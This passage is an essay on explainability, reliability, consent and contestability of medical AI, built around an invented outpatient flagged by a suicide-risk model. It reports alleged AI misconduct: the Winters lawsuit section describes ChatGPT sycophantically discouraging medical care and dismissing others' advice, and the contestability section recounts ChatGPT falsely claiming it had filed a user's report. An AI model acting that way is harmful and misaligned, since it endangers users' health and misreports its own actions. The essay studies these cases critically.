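Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They argue that nobody can follow the steps of a complex algorithm, and that using a second program to explain the first doesn't help because nobody can see whether its explanation is true. But they hold that people can be justified in believing the output of a process they cannot follow if it is right most of the time. Hospital staff may trust a chemotherapy dose, for example, because the system that calculated it is reliable. The evidence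 of reliability comes from outside the system: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma's objection to explanation programs would also count against the systems those programs explain. If outside evidence can show that a dosing system is reliable, it can also show that a program explaining the system is reliable. Mu and Chen collected this kind of evidence when they removed features from a mortality model and compared the actual change in the score with the estimated change. Durán and Jongsma also waver on transparency, writing that their account does not require it but later calling it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

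Other critics add that current explanations give false assurance. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) challenge the idea that explanations will earn health workers' trust and make a model's decisions transparent. Although they defend explanations, Hatherley and colleagues report that explanation programs have produced reassuring accounts of untrained models, and that people have reported about as much trust after reading an empty explanation as after a real one. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which heat maps were worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays, although some clinics were already using such maps for quality control.

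Ghassemi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent version of the reliability argument. The paper proposes that qualified experts certify a system by testing its predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, without making claims about how it works inside.

### The asthma rule

The best-known case against relying on accuracy alone comes from the mid-1990s. A large research project tested whether programs could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a weighted sum like the word-count model described earlier. A less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma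 were less likely to die of pneumonia.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. A program that used this pattern to decide who could go home would have sent away people who badly needed to stay.

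The accuracy scores could not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. The rule made predictions more accurate on those records, so removing it would probably have lowered the score. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, but chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received extra care and looked safer than they were.

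Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of the patients with a model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate curve for each fact about the patient and a few terms for pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here x_j is a fact such as age or heart rate, and f_j is a curve that shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk. The model uses 46 facts and 10 pairs, so a doctor can look at every part of it. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. A doctor who thinks a curve is dangerous can redraw or delete it.

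A later account of the work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that the 1990s network had probably also learned that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based program had no rules about either. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find errors in another.

London replies that the asthma prediction was correct about what the data could show, which was how likely patients were to die given the usual care. In London's view, the mistake was using it to decide who would be safe at home, and the remedy is to test a model on the decision it will inform. I think London is right about the mistake but underestimates the risk of the remedy. A trial of that decision would have revealed the error mainly when asthmatic patients got worse at home, whereas a doctor could see it in the rule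 before anyone was sent there.

### What an average hides

A model can also do well overall and badly for a few patients. In an invented example, the clinic tests its model on 1,000 patients and finds 80 errors. Fifty of these patients have notes on the crisis template, and the model is wrong about 46% of them but only 6% of the others:

(950 × 0.06 + 50 × 0.46) / 1,000 = (57 + 23) / 1,000 = 8%

The clinic would see 92% accuracy overall, while patients on the template would get the wrong label almost half the time. An analyst who compared accuracy across templates would find the problem in minutes. But analysts usually compare groups they have a reason to worry about, such as age groups, and few would think to check templates.

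Similar failures appear when a model moves to a new hospital. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a 2018 study of a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model did very well at first, but its performance fell sharply on images from elsewhere. It had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly for high-risk patients. Testing exposed this shortcut because the researchers tested the model outside the hospitals where it was trained. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends on place, and note that Watson for Oncology, which advises on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

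The choice of score also matters. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that distinguishes bloodstream infections caused by the yeast *Candida* from those caused by bacteria. The model detected 70% of the yeast infections and correctly ruled out yeast in 58% of the bacterial ones. Of the infections it flagged as yeast, 16% were. These figures imply that yeast caused about one infection in ten, so the model was right in roughly 59% of cases. A program that always answered "bacteria" would have been right in about 90%, but would have missed every patient who needed an antifungal drug. Suicide attempts are also rare, so a model that flagged nobody as at risk could look very accurate.

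Models also change after testing, whereas a lithium tablet bought this year contains the same active substance as the one in the trial. *Trust in Medical AI* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has introduced a framework that lets makers keep refining medical products that use AI, and *Responsible application of artificial intelligence in health care* points out that some systems can change their own rules. A clinic that uses a vendor's language model may get a new version it has not tested.

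The clinic could keep one version of the model and repeat the tests before accepting another. Retraining the model on the clinic's own records is riskier. If weekly visits prevent suicide attempts among patients with the crisis template, the next version may learn to predict a lower risk for those patients, much as the pneumonia programs did for patients with asthma.

All of these problems are reasons to test more often and in more places. An explanation could not replace that testing, but it could help identify what to test. If the template had appeared in a list of reasons, the analyst would have known to compare the templates.

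### Why drugs and doctors are imperfect comparisons

Suppose the psychiatrist prescribes lithium and the outpatient asks why. The psychiatrist cannot explain exactly how lithium acts on the brain, but can explain why the patient should take it: her depression keeps coming back, other drugs have not prevented it, and lithium has helped patients like her in trials. If she asks why she needs weekly visits, the psychiatrist can say only that the model labelled her high risk. For a patient who wants to know whether a treatment is meant for someone like her, this gap is more serious than the one about lithium, because it concerns the reasons for treating her rather than how the treatment works.

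A closer comparison is a blood test that predicts a disease for reasons nobody understands. Doctors could reasonably use such a test after good trials. Its patients would at least know what the laboratory had measured, whereas the outpatient does not know which part of a year's notes produced her label.

The comparison with doctors has more force, since their hunches are also opaque and the reasons they give afterwards may be invented. Hatherley and colleagues ask why explanations from programs should have to meet a higher standard than explanations from people. Giacobbe and colleagues answer that doctors probably reason much like one another, while a machine may not reason like them. They suggest that even if a model is more accurate than doctors overall, expert clinicians might easily catch its errors through human intuition or ordinary reasoning. They say this possibility needs research,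 but they already take it as a reason to use AI to assist clinicians rather than replace them.

A patient can also question a doctor, which is useful even if the doctor's account of their own thinking is partly wrong. If the psychiatrist cites the overdose and the outpatient explains that it was an accident with a new prescription, the psychiatrist can reconsider, and the outpatient can judge whether the reply takes account of her explanation. A chat model can also generate a reply, but that reply may be unrelated to what produced her label.

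### Readable models and the price of accuracy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects the choice between accuracy and explanation. Rudin argues that developers should build models people can read rather than add explanations to opaque ones, which is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that Rudin considers the trade-off a myth, particularly for structured data with meaningful entries such as age or blood pressure. People who understand a model's results can process the data better on the next attempt, and may end up with a more accurate model. Rudin would allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only when no readable model is as accurate.

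The pneumonia results support this view. So do the findings of Giacobbe and colleagues that, in their experience with infections, complex models trained on thousands of patients have often done no better than logistic regression. But they also cite successes, such as predicting antibiotic resistance in urinary infections. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. Clinical text is probably one of them, since the attention-based model described earlier rated therapy transcripts much better than word lists did.

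Calling a model "readable" can also overstate what people can learn by reading it. *No silver bullet* argues that people who inspect decision trees and rule lists often cannot extract an explanation that is both correct and free of unnecessary conditions. But a program can compute such explanations efficiently for these models, which is still a large advantage over a transformer.

A clinic could combine the two approaches. A language model would extract facts from the notes, such as "overdose nine years ago" or "denies suicidal ideation", and a short regression would turn those facts into a score. The extraction would be opaque, but the psychiatrist could check every extracted fact against the note, and the template could not affect the score unless it changed one of those facts. Giacobbe and colleagues expect automatic extraction of clinical detail, including from free text, to improve prediction.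 But the score would not reflect anything in the notes that the list of facts left out.

Where the readable model really is less accurate, London's argument gives a way to calculate what its readability has to achieve. Suppose, in another invented example, that the opaque model makes 80 errors in 1,000 patients and a readable one makes 120. If doctors followed both without question, the readable model would cause 40 more errors. Let *c* be the number of wrong outputs that doctors catch and *w* the number of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. The two models break even when

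120 − c_readable + w_readable = 80 − c_opaque + w_opaque

Reading the reasons must therefore remove a net 40 more errors than doctors would remove anyway with the opaque model, after subtracting the correct advice they spoil. The last two rows below show two ways of getting there:

| Model | Errors before review | Errors caught | Right advice overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 80 | 20 | 10 | 70 |
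| Readable, few right answers overturned | 120 | 65 | 15 | 70 |
| Readable, 5% of right answers overturned | 120 | 94 | 44 | 70 |

In the second row, doctors have to catch 54% of the readable model's errors and 25% of the opaque model's. In the third, they have to catch 78% of the readable model's errors, because they change 44 of its 880 right answers to wrong ones. The experiments with clinicians give little reason to expect that reading a model's reasons would bring improvements of this size, though those experiments tested explanations of opaque models, not models that are readable throughout. The target would be much easier to reach if the two models were closer in accuracy.

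Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a less accurate model can also be better for patients because clinicians may ignore advice they do not understand. If doctors make 200 errors per 1,000 patients on their own and ignore the opaque model half the time, regardless of the case, they will make about 140 errors, more than if they had followed the readable model. Their reluctance would affect patients even if it were, as London might say, a prejudice.

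The two sides are closer than their language suggests. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that its benefits outweigh its risks. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard use much the same phrase for a blanket preference for accurate opaque models. A trial could settle which model a hospital should use by giving some doctors the readable one and others the opaque one, then comparing their patients' outcomes.

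### Explanations that are useful but inexact

Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, also argues against explaining opaque models after the fact. A completely faithful explanation would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong somewhere.

This objection applies to an explanation that tries to imitate the whole model. But a statement about one output can be both short and exactly true, such as the counterfactual "on the ordinary template, this note would not have received the label."

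Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations by comparing them to idealised scientific models, which are literally false but still help scientists understand things. In a study they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a model and its heat maps than with the model alone. Those with heat maps were better at following right predictions and overruling wrong ones. This is compatible with the finding that heat maps locate disease less well than radiologists do, since an imperfect map can still draw attention to something. Both results concern images, so they don't show whether a paragraph about a clinical note would help as much.

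They also recommend telling clinicians how developers built the system, what data they used and where it is known to fail. Clinicians can then treat an approximate explanation as one piece of evidence among several, and need not rely on it heavily.

One of their own examples shows where approximation is not enough. A manager rejects a proposal to improve a company's technology and truthfully cites a lack of money, but the real reason is worry about how the change would affect the manager's own job. The stated reason is a good justification, yet finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, the outpatient's paragraph cites poor sleep, which may be a good reason to worry about her. If the label actually depended on the template, she would keep it even after sleeping well for a month.

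### A reliable output and a reason for the patient

Durán and Jongsma themselves do not think reliability settles what a doctor should do. They imagine an algorithm that accurately predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction and want to keep the baby safe. Further tests could measure the risks of treating and of waiting, but someone still has to decide which risk is worse. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) reply in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that they find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They too distinguish being justified in believing a result from being justified in acting on it.

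Durán and Jongsma think that doctors need to explain to patients what a recommended treatment would mean, not how the algorithm works. If an algorithm offers only one treatment, the threat to autonomy comes from the lack of choice, and would be just as great if the algorithm were readable. That is a fair point about choosing between treatments, but the outpatient first wants to know why anyone thinks she needs one.

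The clinic has two questions to answer. The first is whether the label is reliable enough for a particular purpose, which testing can settle. The label may be reliable enough for a phone call but not for a change of medication. The fourth premise is false for this question, because good evidence from patients like her, at this clinic and with this version of the model, can take the place of reasons, and an explanation without such evidence would be a poor substitute for it.

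More testing cannot answer the separate question of whether anyone has given the outpatient reasons. Suppose the clinic has shown that 8 in 100 patients with her label attempt suicide within a year. Her psychiatrist can tell her so, and it is a reason to accept the call. But every patient with the label would hear the same figure, even one who got the label because a nurse had pasted a paragraph into the wrong file.

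## Understanding and consent: what patients need to know

Before the outpatient agrees to weekly visits, her psychiatrist can tell her how often patients with her label attempt suicide. According to the argument's third premise, that figure is not enough, because a patient without reliable reasons cannot properly consent to decisions based on a model's output. But doctors have long asked patients to agree to things they only partly understand, so anyone defending the premise needs to explain which reasons a patient must have.

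### Shared decisions without reasons

Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, give a detailed defence of the premise. They start from the ideal of patient-centred medicine, in which the doctor explains how the symptoms bear on the diagnosis and the treatments, the patient explains what matters to her, and they decide together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

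1. Some AI systems will become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than the best doctors.
2. Other things being equal, doctors ought to follow a source that is better than they are.
3. Nobody can explain why these systems produce the outputs they do.
4. Doctors who follow them therefore cannot explain their own recommendations.
5. Patients need such explanations to make informed and rational decisions.

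A doctor who follows the best source available therefore leaves the patient to decide with less understanding.

In their example, a network trained on the records of millions of patients gives a patient called Mary a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. Her doctor believes the figure, because the network is more accurate than any specialist, but has no answer when Mary asks why *her* risk is so high. In a second version, the network ranks treatments. It gives the removal of both breasts a high chance of success, and chemotherapy and hormone treatment low chances. Mary would much prefer hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of every option but cannot tell her why hormone treatment ranks so badly.

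Bjerring and Busch deliberately chose an extreme case, and they do not conclude that hospitals should refuse such systems. They leave open whether the technology or the ideal should give way. They also accept that a doctor using an opaque model can still respect a patient's values, since Mary and her doctor can look for another treatment if surgery conflicts with hers.

The duty to follow the better source may require a doctor to believe a probability, but the doctor can still look for other grounds. The psychiatrist can phone the outpatient and ask about her week, which may or may not reveal reasons for concern that they can discuss. The conflict is sharpest when the output is the only ground for treatment and no examination can check it. Mary's risk estimate is an example, because it concerns a cancer she does not yet have.

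Opacity is also only part of the reason Mary can't get an answer. In the example, medical science has no causal explanation for the patterns the network found. Even if engineers could read the network perfectly, Mary would learn which facts produced the 92%, but not why women with those facts in their records tend to get cancer. Bjerring and Busch come close to this point in a note, where they doubt that even scientists would find a list of 1,237 patient variables and their ranges useful in practice.

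A list of the main facts could still help Mary spot errors in her file. If the network had relied on a sister's cancer that a clerk entered there by mistake, Mary would be the person most likely to notice.

### How much a patient has to understand

Bjerring and Busch distinguish opaque networks from the scans, blood tests and drugs that patients accept without knowing how they work. They say some expert can usually explain a test. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can partly answer the patient's questions by describing who took part in the trials, how researchers measured the effect and how large it was. But a network might sort patients by a mixture of schooling, distance to work, coffee, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would leave the doctor with nothing sensible to tell the patient.

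But most of what the doctor can say about the drug comes from testing, and a hospital could collect the same kind of information about a model. The hospital could report who was in the test group, how often the model was right about women of Mary's age, and how much patients benefited when doctors followed it. In *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes argues that the explainability patients and physicians need for autonomy can come partly from rigorous validation of the model.

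Mary's choice of treatment shows how far such information goes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 in 100 women like her are free of cancer five years after the surgery, and 60 in 100 after hormone treatment. Let *a* be the value she places on being free of cancer at that point and *b* the value she places on keeping her breasts. If the two values simply add up, and hormone treatment lets her keep her breasts, surgery is the better choice when

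0.90a > 0.60a + b, which means b < 0.30a

If keeping her breasts matters a fifth as much to the patient as being free of cancer, she should choose surgery. If it matters half as much, she should choose the hormones. She can work this out without knowing anything about the network's computation. But she needs to know what "success" means, since a model that ranks treatments by survival may order them differently from one that ranks them by quality of life. The developers can tell her doctor this even if the network is opaque.

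Mary cannot check whether the figures describe women like her. Hormone treatment works on tumours that have hormone receptors. If the 60 came mostly from women whose tumours had few receptors, and Mary's tumour has many, her chances with hormone treatment would be better. An oncologist would think of receptors without the network's help, but nobody would know to look for a decisive difference that medicine has not yet recognised.

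The premise is therefore too strong as a claim about consent in general. A patient can knowingly accept a gamble if someone accurately describes the odds and the stakes. To decide about the weekly visits, the outpatient needs to know what the label predicts and over what period, how often it is right, what the visits involve, who can see the flag and what happens if she declines. Her clinic could put all of this on one page. She could then make an informed decision without knowing whether the label reflects anything about her.

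How much of this to explain also depends on the patient. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge evidence that people with cancer differ in how much they want to take part in decisions. A clinic can respect that by offering the page and letting patients choose how much of it to go through.

Bjerring and Busch also worry that if patients distrust recommendations that come without reasons, a doctor may feel pushed to recommend a less effective treatment that the patient will accept. That could happen, but empty explanations can earn as much trust as real ones, so a doctor could also win Mary's trust with reasons that have nothing to do with the network's ranking.

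### Whether doctors have to mention the model

The outpatient can't ask any of these questions if nobody tells her that a model was involved. Many ethicists think that doctors have a duty to tell patients. One argument for this duty is based on the right to refuse. Bjerring and Busch cite the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who argue that patients may have a right to withdraw from diagnosis and treatment that involve AI. Patients can exercise such a right only if they know that AI is involved.

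Another argument is that consent requires telling patients anything that would affect their decision. A Gallup poll from November 2026 suggests that AI involvement can affect it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* that providers underestimate how willing patients are to let AI decide about their care, though human oversight is what persuades patients. A patient who would accept an AI's decision only if a clinician had checked it has good reason to want to know whether one did.

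The philosopher Joshua Hatherley rejects the duty to disclose in *Are Clinicians Ethically Obligated to Disclose Their Use of Medical Machine Learning Systems to Patients?* (2024). He finds the arguments from risk, rights, relevance to the decision and autonomy unconvincing, and warns that a disclosure rule could harm patients by giving others a way to avoid accountability. For example, a clinic might add a sentence about AI to its registration form and later claim that a patient had accepted the risk of a wrong label.

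Disclosure may also penalise doctors who disagree with an AI. Shannon (2026), in *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*, describes a study in which people attended a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model. When an AI disagreed with this doctor, participants perceived the doctor as lazier and less certain. Real patients may well judge a psychiatrist they know more generously. If they do not, a psychiatrist who admits to disagreeing with the label will lose some of the outpatient's confidence, and will have a reason to accept the model's label next time or not mention disagreeing with it.

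These objections count against a rule that covers every use of software, but they are much weaker when an output changes what happens to the patient. A patient doesn't need to know that a program corrected the spelling in a letter. But the outpatient got a phone call because of a label her psychiatrist had not expected. If nobody mentions the model, she will probably assume the psychiatrist saw something worrying in her, and may spend days trying to work out what she said. Telling her about the label corrects that false belief, even if no one can explain it.

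The outpatient also needs to hear what the psychiatrist thinks. Ankolekar (2026) points out that when a clinician has already deferred to an algorithm, their explanation may reflect the algorithm's conclusion rather than an independent assessment. If the psychiatrist says, "The model rates you as high risk, and when I saw you I did not think you were," the outpatient learns that there are two opinions and which one she can question.

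### What patients prefer and what they can use

In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 62.0% of 12,652 respondents were positive about health care facilities that use AI to assist with diagnosis. The share was 46.2% among people who reported no knowledge of AI and 79.7% among self-described experts. People who know more about AI may have better reasons to trust it, or they may have been more enthusiastic about it to begin with.

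This general attitude does not show whether patients would give up accuracy to get an explanation. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues asked two citizens' juries in Britain about that choice in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios but valued explanation at least as much as accuracy in the scenarios outside health care. They wanted explanations partly because people could learn from them and improve their future prospects, and a rejected job applicant can do this more easily than someone having a stroke. The result fits London's argument for the more accurate model. But the jurors were considering medical decisions in general, and Mary might answer differently with an operation booked for next week.

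Patients and doctors may also want different kinds of explanation. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence Preferences During Diagnosis* (2026) used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones, which describe what would have led to a different result. That makes sense for someone who wonders what she could have done, or could still do. But the outpatient could easily mistake a statement about what would have changed her label for advice on how to become safer.

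Explanations can also mislead lay people, as the paragraphs of reasons in the melanoma experiment did when the model was wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* gives a more hopeful example, with lay people interpreting radiology reports. In some tasks where both they and the AI were wrong, participants switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The paper suggests that explanations can make people reflect on their own decisions. A bad reason can evidently help a reader who notices that it is bad, but noticing is harder for a patient with no report or photograph to compare it with.

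Language models are more clearly useful for explaining a patient's care. *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations* tested an app that rewrites medical notes for a particular reader. Its 54 participants preferred the rewritten version in 70.0% of 270 ratings and the original in 20.7%. They answered 583 of 594 factual questions correctly. Their preference for the rewritten version was weakest for a note on chronic migraine rewritten for a teenager and a mental health note rewritten for a child, and strongest for a note on post-COVID symptoms written for an adult.

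Ankolekar notes that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with health information, so clearer notes could help many people. The app's model is as opaque as other transformers, but a clinician can compare the new text with the original note and correct it. An opaque model can therefore improve a patient's understanding of her illness. The outpatient's clinic could use one to put her treatment plan into plain language, even though the same technology cannot show her why she got her label.

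### Asking a chatbot without a doctor

People who consult a chatbot at home usually have no clinician to check its answers. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, measured how well people manage without that check. The 1,298 participants, all members of the public, received descriptions of medical situations and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the control group used whatever source they liked.

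| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Much of the models' knowledge did not help participants, because they left out important details or did not take up a correct suggestion. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to go to an emergency department and the other to lie down in a dark room.

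Explaining either answer would not have made up for symptoms the person never mentioned. Follow-up questions might have brought those symptoms out, and a doctor would have asked them. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. The participants were also calm people playing a part, whereas many people who turn to a chatbot about their mental health do so when they are most distressed.

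Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that people in distress need more help with interpretation than other users. Drawing on earlier psychological research, they explain that distress makes it harder to process new information and easier to jump to conclusions. People in distress more often see threats around them and read neutral remarks as about themselves. They are also more likely to accept new information as fact and treat it as an instruction, especially if it seems to come from an authority.

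People can come to give a chatbot that authority because it is good at something else. In one interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, none of the participants had first used a chatbot for mental health support, and several had started with programming. In another, a user described ChatGPT's advice as "pure science". Someone who has relied on a chatbot for months to fix spreadsheets may trust its advice about a divorce or a diagnosis just as much. Pendse and colleagues also mention a woman who stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her she did not have schizophrenia.

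Therapists usually prevent this kind of confusion by explaining at the start what therapy involves, what its limits are and what stays confidential, and by making clear that the client is the expert on her own experience. Chatbots rarely give such an introduction, so people discover a chatbot's limits when they reach them. Interviewees described feeling shocked and rejected when a chatbot suddenly refused to continue.

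### Reflective interpretability

Adding reasons to each answer might make matters worse, because more text can make an answer look more valid and the reader less watchful. Pendse and colleagues also dislike the idea of an explanation that a passive patient receives from an expert. They propose what they call reflective interpretability, which has three parts:

- Users can actively make sense of how the model generated an output.
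- Users know the fixed limits of the support on offer and what triggers them.
- The interface encourages users to reflect on outputs and interpret them in ways that serve their long-term well-being.

Four proposed chatbot designs draw on mental health care. The first copies the way therapists introduce themselves. When a conversation turns to mental health, the chatbot describes its role, training data and limits, and asks what kind of support the user wants. The second is based on advance directives, documents in which people set out how they want others to treat them in a crisis. Users would describe their warning signs and name people they trust, and the chatbot could later suggest calling one of those people. The third resembles the way a psychiatrist adjusts a dose. The chatbot would ask which approaches help, and could show how the conversation might have gone under a different kind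 of therapy. The fourth is a channel for reporting harmful conversations to a team that investigates and replies.

Pendse and colleagues do not test these proposals, but they call for experiments and interviews to find out which designs make people reflect. They suggest measuring users' sense of agency with an existing questionnaire, the State Hope Scale, and using another to check that the additions do not discourage people from seeking support. The second check matters because the lack of barriers is why many people use chatbots. They also worry that showing users a model's chain of thought could make them feel manipulated, for example if they read "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs".

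Their own account of distress is a problem for some of the designs. If acute distress makes it hard to process new information, a prompt that asks for reflection arrives when the user is least able to respond. The advance directive avoids this problem because people would write it while well. It should work best for someone like the outpatient, who has been through several episodes and knows how they begin. Someone whose first episode of psychosis starts during a long conversation with a chatbot would have little to write down beforehand.

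The designs also do little about inference opacity. A general description of training data cannot explain why a user got this answer, and the chatbot's own explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer. The proposal would improve her understanding of the chatbot's role and limits, which may be more urgent if she is about to stop taking her medication.

### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs usually caused by a blood clot. The lawsuit describes ChatGPT giving him plenty of reasons for its advice.

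According to the complaint, as Quartz (2026) summarises it, Winters spent months asking ChatGPT-4o about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot allegedly told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. When he said that members of his church were urging him to go to hospital, it allegedly replied that most people did not understand his kind of recovery. When he asked about groin pain in July 2025, ChatGPT allegedly called the symptom minor and told him that "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". He was in intensive care hours later. The suit claims that one of his doctors attributed the clots partly to the long periods of inactivity.

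OpenAI's spokesperson answered that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He pointed out that the terms of service address this, and said that newer versions are better at recognising when a user should seek medical attention.

If the allegations are true, more explanation of the usual kind probably wouldn't have helped Winters. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from his lawyers, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT attributed his symptoms to something else for six weeks. He therefore already had an explanation for his symptoms, and a more detailed one might have kept him at home longer.

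A faithful explanation might have helped. The lawyers describe the chatbot's tone as sycophantic, meaning that it flattered Winters and told him what he wanted to hear. If its reassurance did depend on his faith and his wish to recover at home, a reader who learned this would have had a strong reason to ignore the reassurance. But no chatbot can reliably explain itself this way, and Winters would have had to believe the explanation over months of friendly advice to the contrary.

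A much simpler message would have helped him. Weeks of sitting still make blood clots more likely, and pain in the groin can be a sign of one. Those two facts, with advice to get an examination that day, would have given him a sound reason to act, even if they revealed nothing about the model. Triage nurses work from similar warning signs, and developers can build them into a chatbot as a fixed rule that conversation cannot override. Limits stated in the terms of service are no substitute, because a person with a new pain reads the reply on the screen rather than the terms.

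The chatbot's alleged reply about the church members is more directly relevant to his agency. The church members could not explain his symptoms either, but they were urging him to see people who could examine him. If the chatbot dismissed their advice, as alleged, it weakened the only check he still had on its answers.

Winters is asking for damages and for tighter restrictions on what ChatGPT can say about diagnosis and treatment. He also wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, a service that invites users to upload their medical records, until independent evaluators have reviewed its safety. Such evaluators could test OpenAI's claim about its newer models even if they couldn't explain any of the models' outputs. They would need to use long conversations like the one in the complaint, in which a user with worsening symptoms keeps hoping to hear that he can stay at home.

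## Contesting an output: what a challenge requires

Suppose the outpatient learns of the label from her psychiatrist, thinks it is wrong, and wants the clinic to remove it, along with the flag that other departments can see. Whether she succeeds depends on the contestability of the decision process, meaning whether an affected person can challenge an output and have it changed. Güzey, Uçar and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent Explainability and Contestability for Trustworthy Medical Artificial Intelligence*, treat explainability as enabling contestability. It often does, but a clinic can have either one without the other.

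At one imaginary clinic, the engineers can read their model perfectly. They tell the outpatient, truthfully, that she received her label only because of the nurse's crisis template. She fully understands the output but cannot change it, because labels stay on file for a year and nobody on the staff has the authority to remove one.

At another clinic, any patient can ask a second psychiatrist to review a label. The reviewer can remove it but never gives reasons, and nobody can tell the patient what produced it. The label is contestable, since she may well get it removed. But she doesn't know whether to talk to the reviewer about her sleep, the overdose or something else. If the label stays, she can't tell whether the reviewer examined her case afresh or went along with the model.

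Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, call a bare right to contest "empty", because being allowed to disagree does not help the patient. They argue for a right to effective contestation, including a right to an adequate explanation. This slightly undervalues the review at the second clinic. A psychiatrist who examines the outpatient before looking at the label brings new evidence about her and could correct a mistake that no explanation would expose. The review is much weaker if the psychiatrist sees the label first, since physicians in the dermatology experiment deferred more when they saw the model's output before forming their own view. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (2025), Ploug and Holm accept that effective contestation goes beyond explainability and may sometimes require a second opinion.

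A complaint also has to reach someone who can act on it. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. He tried to report this so that OpenAI could fix the problem for other users. ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report, and OpenAI's support team sent him boilerplate about personalisation settings and hallucinations.

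### Four matters a patient may contest

Ploug and Holm start from the interests a patient needs to protect and work out what information she would need. They arrive at thirteen items under four headings:

| What she may contest | What the clinic must be able to tell her | What the outpatient might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use of her data | Types of data; their sources | Did the model use notes from other departments? |
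| Bias | Training data; who labelled them; which biases someone tested for | Did the training records include many patients like me? |
| Performance | Accuracy; how it was tested; key inputs behind the output; alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to reconsideration | What in my notes counted most, and what would change the result? |
| Division of labour | The model's part; the staff's part; who is responsible | Did anyone read my notes before phoning me? |

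The right to contest the use of data rests on privacy and protection from harm, and the right to contest bias rests on protection from discrimination. The other two rights also protect patients from harm. A badly organised clinic can harm patients even when its model is good, for example if staff stop making their own diagnoses.

The clinic must tell each patient when it has used AI advice, but it doesn't have to give every patient all thirteen items. If a patient objects, the clinic must be able to supply the rest, and it must train its staff to help her understand them.

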